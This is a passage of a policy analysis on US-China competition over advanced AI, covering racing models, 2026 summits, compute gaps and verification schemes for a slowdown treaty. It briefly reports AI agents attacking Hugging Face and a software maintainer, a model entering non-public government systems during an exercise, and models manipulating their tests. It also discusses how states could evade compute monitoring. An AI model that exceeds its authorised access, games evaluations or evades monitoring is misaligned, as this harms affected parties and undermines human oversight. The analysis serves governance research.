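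Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligent system could defeat a nuclear power's forces, rival states would rationally treat an American project to build one as a threat to their existence. Those states might sabotage or bomb the project's data centres before it was finished. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but rivals could still steal the results through spying and keep pace. If their spying failed, they would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see this danger as a reason for both sides to prefer restraint, but it could also persuade a frightened government to rush to finish before anyone could stop it.

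Racing also leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that when developers hurry, they spend less time at each level of capability and so learn less about controlling AI before reaching the next one. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends partly on the race, whereas the two-state game treats it as fixed.

### When governments disagree about the danger

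Most of these models assume that both sides see the same risk. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later research. In the two-state game, the outcome can depend heavily on this assumption.

Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other puts it at 10%. If its rival holds back, the less worried government values racing at 7.8 and holding back at 6, so it will race whatever the other does. The more worried government can predict this, and expects −8.2 from holding back alone and −6.4 from racing. It therefore races too, although it values mutual restraint at 6.

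Yet the less worried government would also gain from an agreement that both sides kept, since it values mutual restraint at 6 and a mutual race at only 1.9. It would still cheat if it could do so without consequences, but in this example a penalty worth more than 1.8 would remove the temptation if it were sure to be imposed. Disagreement about the danger therefore rules out an agreement based on trust alone, but not necessarily one with inspections and penalties.

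Two governments may agree on how dangerous advanced AI is without knowing that they agree. Even if both put the risk at 5%, each needs to be 56% sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Public statements are poor evidence of what a government believes, because it has a motive to exaggerate the danger if it wants its rival to slow down, or to understate it if it wants a better deal.

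Beliefs about a rival's progress can matter just as much. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might similarly accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

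### Why companies are easier to restrain than states

Companies face many of the same incentives, but they are subject to a government. A law that limits them all keeps a cautious company from losing customers to a faster rival, and courts can punish any company that breaks it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such a law could change. Its model follows three competing laboratories from when AI automates the engineering work of AI research until AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its haste creates.

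| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with a quarter of each laboratory's compute reserved for safety | – | 54% |
| A common limit on research that maximises the laboratories' joint interest | 69 months | 4% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. If one laboratory adopts the common limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly and risk falls much less. Gan also finds that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it requires audits but does not reduce what each company gains from speed.

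No government can impose a common limit on another country's laboratories. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion model of two countries, monitoring has to partly take the place of law by deterring a secret advance that would bring benefits later. A government that slows its own companies also gives up some of its lead over foreign ones, and its own companies will cite that loss when they argue against the law. Roussel and colleagues add that a government is not really a single player. An American president who faces an election within four years may value a visible lead now more than a lower risk later.

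A leading state has some freedom to act alone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can use some of its lead to take more precautions without losing the race. For example, a country whose companies were a year ahead could make them spend several months on safety and still stay in front. It could not repeat this indefinitely, and a rival that learned of the delay might speed up. The United States' freedom to act alone therefore depends on how far ahead of China it is.

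## How the United States and China have responded to calls for restraint

In the autumn of 2026, the head of a leading American AI company publicly asked for a slowdown. Within ten weeks, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had met twice. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing AI. In the first step, which any company can take alone, a company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Amodei calls this the key to verifying promises about pacing, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a company is keeping them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with their governments' support where the law is an obstacle. In the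 third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down before China had promised anything, though he does not insist on this order. He believes they can slow down without giving up the American lead. He also opposes a complete halt to building AI, partly because this might leave it to authoritarian powers. Under this plan, China would join last and, if all goes well, stay behind, so its leaders have little reason to take part unless they fear losing control of AI themselves.

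Other company heads have supported parts of this, and Sam Altman has gone quite far. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators in November, and at the end of that month he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become but gave no figure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Elon Musk signed that year's call for a six-month pause. Google and Musk's xAI have also joined the White House Accord, but none of this obliges either company to slow down now.

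### Why both governments objected

Trump called the danger a hoax in September, and his main reason for rejecting limits is competition. He has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In November he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations that would "control and suppress" the technology.

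His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has given a fuller justification. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead helps a country defend itself against foreign hackers, but it helps much less against the country's own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the software maintainer in July were American.

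China's foreign ministry called the warnings about AI fearmongering, but the Chinese government's own safety framework lists loss of control among the risks of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that on the day Trump said China wanted to leave things as they were, Xi urged him to keep AI under human control.

Beijing objects more consistently to who would make the rules. Asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains. 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said nobody should divide the field by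 ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. Amodei's second step, in which democracies first agree among themselves, would invite the same objection.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each as seeing the other as the problem. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared it was losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

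### Official talks before the summit

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement set a precedent for dealing with one specific danger, but it did not limit the development of AI.

Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration. Former American officials interviewed for Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) supported the meeting partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials could hope to learn the same about the United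 States, so both sides have a reason to attend even if neither intends to show restraint.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counted this round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

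### What the September summit produced

After Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments each published an account of it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the statement from China's State Council. The two accounts agree on nearly everything but differ on the terms.

| | White House | Chinese government |
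|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning system | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so talks about it may not be about systems far beyond human ability, let alone a ban on them.

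The difference over the date could matter more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) repeats.

Neither text mentions a limit on training, a safety test or an inspection. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two sides did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

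### What the incident channel could do

Some people have compared the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made misunderstandings easier to clear up, but it did not limit either country's weapons.

An AI channel could be useful in the same way. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for an American cyberattack. If they believed it, a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation.

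The governments have not explained when they would send such a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what should happen after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

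*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the original proposal for an alert system covered incidents that threaten national security. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it did so little damage. But it revealed more about how groups of agents can behave than many security failures that did more damage. A channel meant to help both countries learn about loss of control would need a lower threshold than one meant only to prevent a war.

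A government can only report an incident it knows about, so the channel also depends on companies noticing incidents and on each country's rules for reporting them.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Both sides had plans for the November meeting. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also warned both countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Yeshiva World, *NO ILLUSIONS*).

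The Chinese plans appear in an article by 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The author is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They said September had been too rushed for details, which the two countries planned to take up in November. The article suggests three topics:

- **Grading risks.** The two countries would define a major risk and decide which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control.
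- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle what to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report.
- **Widening the talks.** China would take a full part in discussions about AI, and more countries would have a say.

The first two topics would fill most of the gaps in the incident channel, and a penalty for failing to report would go further than anything the governments have announced. The topics also fit Bessent's agenda quite well, because regulators cannot assess a model before deployment until they decide which risks to look for. However, the article is not an official negotiating position, and China's public summary of the September agreement did not include Bessent's topics.

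It is unclear whether the meeting took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, the agreement does not require either country to change anything.

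Bessent reported that both leaders wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation. This extends the principle of the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons. It would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but it would not slow automated AI research, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

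These talks only weakly support the claim that rivals will not hold back together. Neither government is known to have offered to slow down if the other did the same, so nobody knows how the other would respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

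### How close the race is

The United States has the best models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons use only models that the public can test. Anthropic has stronger models that it has not released, so the real gap may be wider unless Chinese companies are also holding models back.

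The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November) compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. Even if Huawei doubled the site's capacity every six months, it would take almost two years to match what Colossus 2 has now.

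The comparison can show how compute relates to the lag between models, although two sites do not represent two countries. At the pace of software progress Chan and colleagues estimate, a developer with 7% of a rival's compute could train an equally good model about 17 months later. Epoch AI measured a lag less than half as long. One possible reason is that the leading companies do not use a whole data centre for one model, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took surprisingly little compute. Chinese developers may also learn from American models, and they can rent chips abroad.

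On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. The best chip that China may buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent describes as second-tier. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips. This suggests that the controls are being evaded.

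The chip controls help the United States keep its lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over the controls remained unresolved after the November meeting. Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to make their own chips. Bessent says these companies are trying but are probably many years behind. If both are right, the controls restrain China for now but will give the United States less to bargain with later.

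### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Many Americans who oppose a slowdown assume that China's government wants to build superintelligence first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before anyone else.

China's main policy documents have a different emphasis. A 2017 plan aims to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal that leaves largely open what kind of AI to build. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science, health care and public services. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can meet these targets with cheap, reliable models, without building superintelligence.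 In April 2025 Xi told the party's leadership that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, and called for early warning and emergency systems to keep it controllable.

Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI or beyond. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented artificial superintelligence as the stage after AGI. American companies set similar goals without a government plan. China's leaders could support such projects or stop them.

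Specialists disagree on how to interpret this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence does not support the popular view that the two states are racing for decisive superiority through superintelligence, and that repeating this view could make it come true. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, think Americans may overlook a Chinese pursuit of AGI because it does not rely only on ever larger language models. They point to state-supported work, in Wuhan for example, on brain-inspired AI and on systems that learn by acting in the physical world.

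The chip trade offers some indirect evidence that Beijing currently cares more about independence than about the fastest possible progress. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every good chip it could get, but Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry. Other explanations are possible, such as cheaper access to chips abroad or a secret programme.

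On this evidence, China is racing to spread AI through its economy and to free itself from American suppliers. It is probably not yet racing to build superintelligence at any cost. This could change quickly. If Chinese leaders concluded that American companies were about to automate AI research, they might start the race to superintelligence that Americans already believe is under way.

### How long a slowdown the lead would allow

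Amodei thinks a modest slowdown would still leave the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is too short for the years of safety work it considers necessary.

Let *L* be the American lead, in months of progress at the normal pace. Suppose American developers slow to a fraction *f* of that pace and Chinese developers to a larger fraction *g*. China catches up after *L* / (*g* − *f*) months. By then, American developers have delayed their own progress by

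*L* × (1 − *f*) / (*g* − *f*) months.

If China does not slow down at all, *g* is 1 and the delay is *L*. A partial slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. With a seven-month lead, the United States can delay dangerous AI by a total of seven months before China catches up, whether American companies stop completely or work at half speed for 14 months.

The table shows the total delay, in months, if American developers work at half speed.

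| What Chinese developers do | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their normal pace | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Slow by a quarter | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Slow by 40% | 20 | 35 | 60 |

Amodei is therefore right that the United States could slow down briefly and keep its lead. Using three months of a seven-month lead would leave four. But he also hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which a seven-month lead cannot provide unless China slows down too. The AI Futures Project's objection is stronger, because Larsen and Dean do not expect even a year to be enough.

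China might slow down without agreeing to. If its developers depend partly on copying American advances, they will have less to copy when American companies hold back, and tighter chip controls could slow them further. A 25% reduction would double the delay in the table. The controls could also become more effective as AI takes over research, which will need many chips, so the American lead might grow when the United States most needed it.

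The calculation assumes that progress otherwise continues at a steady pace and that Chinese companies have to catch up through their own work. If thieves stole the weights of the best American model, most of the lead could disappear at once, along with the time it allows for a slowdown. Amodei's plan therefore depends on better security, which was also one of his reasons for delaying Anthropic's next training run.

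## How an agreement could hold without trust

A slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead requires China's cooperation, and neither government will trust the other to comply. Wagman thinks an agreement could hold without that trust. No inspection system can be perfect, but it may be enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and so damaging to the cheater, that each side does better by keeping the agreement.

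### What a state would have to check

Each side would want to know that its rival is using its declared chips as claimed and has no undeclared ones. Almost every proposal starts with chips, because code is easy to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it.

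**Locating chips.** Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few factories could start counting new chips now. China's own chip factories are a growing exception, and the accuracy of a count there would depend on how much access Beijing allowed.

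Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Governments would have to trace them through sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Scher and colleagues express a site's computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

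Governments could start inspecting data centres today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit a site, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is plausible for sites the inspectors know about.

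Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits, but they require more research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress towards one.

A chip count does not show whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one, which engineers call inference. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could slow the connections down. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, it could still send plenty of text, but ordinary training would be very slow because racks constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a single exchange would take about 28 hours.

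A cheater could compress the corrections and send them less often. If exchanges were 40 times smaller and happened after every five minutes of calculation, each one would take about 42 minutes. Training would then be roughly nine times slower but still possible. Nobody knows how well such methods would work for the largest models.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of jobs to check that the results match what the data centre declared. If they reran one job in a thousand, someone who hid 100 illegal jobs would have a 90% chance of escaping detection, but someone who hid 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. This works well against large-scale training as long as the rules also limit the size of each job. But whoever reruns a job may learn the other side's trade secrets or see its users' private messages. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this, but they take vastly more computation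 than the jobs they check.

This part of verification is the least mature. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for rival states, is a working draft whose author asks engineers to point out its errors. Harack, Trager and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Training in a few large data centres is much easier to cover in an agreement than the military use of AI, which Trump and Xi discussed in November.

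**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** Satellites can already find large data centres, and employees can report what the chips inside are calculating, which satellites cannot see. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a small group that foreign agencies could watch. Governments can start protecting and rewarding whistleblowers without any new technology. But human sources may become less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might talk.

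### The draft agreement, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' newer draft, which has 15 articles, is much more detailed.

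| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I–II: Purpose and definitions | Members may not build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build it. |
| III: Governance | A council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. A technical body runs the monitoring and can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. |
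| IV: Training | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| V: Existing chips | Within 120 days, members move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. They update the register at least every 90 days. |
| VI: New chips | Inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Members normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. |
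| VII: Use of chips | Inspectors continuously check what the chips are doing. Owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check adequately. |
| VIII–IX: Research | Members restrict research into more capable general AI, more efficient training and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. |
| X: Information | Members share intelligence and offer whistleblowers asylum. They must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling an inspection, up to 20 times a year. |
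| XI: Disputes | An accused government responds within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The council can call for sanctions or require the government to give up AI hardware. |
| XII: Protective actions | As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that are being used to build superintelligence. |
| XIII: Reviews | The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. |
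| XIV: Revision | The council alone can amend the agreement. It holds a review conference every three years. |
| XV: Withdrawal | A member may leave with 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. |

The limit of 16 chips would make illegal training impractically slow. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

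The training limits are already outdated. The limit of 10^24 operations is a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier, needed. If software has improved since August 2025 at the pace Chan and colleagues estimate, a run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 did in August 2025, which is four times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The limit as written therefore no longer provides a safety margin, although the technical body could lower it and inspectors would allow only approved training methods.

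The draft lets companies keep running existing models because in 2025 such models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. By late 2026, models were doing a large share of it. Scher and colleagues warned that if this happened before an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for as well as how they train new ones. They expected this to require more invasive checks and were unsure how hard it would be.

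The restrictions on research are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips cannot last without a ban, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But thousands of people around the world already know how to train language models, and an inspector may struggle to tell research on a better medical tool from research on a better general model.

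Under the council's rules, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China. This creates a gap in enforcement because either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's own council vote to stop it.

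After a veto, a suspicious government could still use its own intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The draft says members will not treat a justified attack as aggression. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would probably ignore this. The clause is more credible against a smaller state that the United States and China both want to stop.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication, followed by advance notice of large training runs, trials of the inspection methods and finally binding limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September belongs to the early stages.

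### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes Plan A, which is the group's recommendation to governments and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, countries first declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models. When training resumes, frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not the weights. Both countries then raise a common ceiling on capabilities. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend years using it for alignment research inside sealed data centres.

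The AI Futures Project prefers this to an indefinite halt because it doubts that any agreement will last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an AI agreement is likely to collapse eventually, governments should use the time it provides.

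Hidden chips are the other reason for a time limit. Alexander reports that the group expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on slowing software progress. At the pace of progress Chan and colleagues estimate, a project with 1.5% of today's chips could, after about 27 months, train a model as good as one trained now on all of today's chips.

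Plan A tries to slow this progress, but it also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which could help a secret project. A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* wanted to ban researchers from sharing new methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. He has a point, but publishing more efficient methods also makes each hidden chip more dangerous.

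The scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia to discourage either side from leaving the agreement. If the agreement failed, each country could quickly seize the other's data centres, so each would destroy its own chips first. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". This arrangement would reduce the advantage of breaking the agreement, but Congress would have to let American companies build their most valuable facilities in a country bordering China.

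Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that verification can replace trust. Both sides would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for making decisions, so the two governments would see almost everything but might not agree on how to respond.

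Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. On the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, AI could replace the best human researchers before the monitoring technology is ready. Governments would then have to begin with cruder measures, such as switching chips off or cutting the connections between them.

### Pressure through trade

These plans assume that China wants an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to restrict trade unless China agrees to a mutual AI slowdown.

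Their objection applies to Dario Amodei's plan, under which democracies would slow down without giving up their lead. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, because a country that is behind has reason to welcome an agreement that enforces parity. The two views are compatible if an agreement lets China catch up, but then American leaders would be the ones who need persuading.

Threatening to withhold chips gives the United States little leverage, because it already restricts the best ones and Beijing does not want Chinese companies to buy the H200s that are still allowed. Those companies have ordered few H200s, and the US commerce secretary considered China's own policy an obstacle to the sales, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times in May 2026.

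Broader trade restrictions would hurt China more, but it could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by limiting exports of rare earth metals. China would also have no reason to slow down unless it believed the restrictions would end once it complied.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent rule instead of a threat. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would put considerable pressure on countries that cannot make such chips, but less on China.

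### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may restrain each other even without an agreement. If one state seems about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. No state would try to gain dominance, because each would know this. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

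States have used such methods before. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. They also mention the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers.

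The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under deterrence by sabotage, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, based on its own judgement of how close the rival is. Outsiders can easily misjudge this, so a government could attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Bombing may not stop a project that has copies of its model elsewhere.

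Hendrycks and his co-authors want to reduce these dangers by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres away from cities. More openness about what the data centres are doing would also help. These measures require much of the communication and inspection that an agreement would provide, so the threat of sabotage is more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

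### Shared warning signs and agreed brakes

Wagman's proposal would ask less of both governments than the draft treaty or Plan A. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI, but neither wants AI to escape control or help someone make a biological weapon. Wagman would have them agree on signs that AI is approaching such abilities, for example:

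- AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people.
- Models are getting better at manipulating the tests they take.
- Models are quickly gaining dangerous biological or hacking skills.
- A developer is using unusually large amounts of compute.
- Developers are adopting methods that make it harder for people to see what their AI is doing.

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Negotiators would not have to set a permanent limit on the pace of development, and a country that expected AI to stay harmless would give up little by signing. An agreed list of signs would also make each country less likely to mistake the other's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance.

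Several of the signs had already appeared by the autumn of 2026. Negotiators would therefore have to set exact thresholds, and a government whose companies were close to a threshold would argue for a higher one. Negotiators would also need a way to see the evidence. Foreign agencies may notice a surge in electricity use, but only the company knows how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman suggests that embedded evaluators, such as those Amodei proposes, could partly solve this problem. For a foreign government to believe the evaluators, they would have to be people it accepted and have access to both Chinese and American companies.

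### What happened to earlier agreements

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards. The authority would have inspected every country, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, so no inspections took place, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

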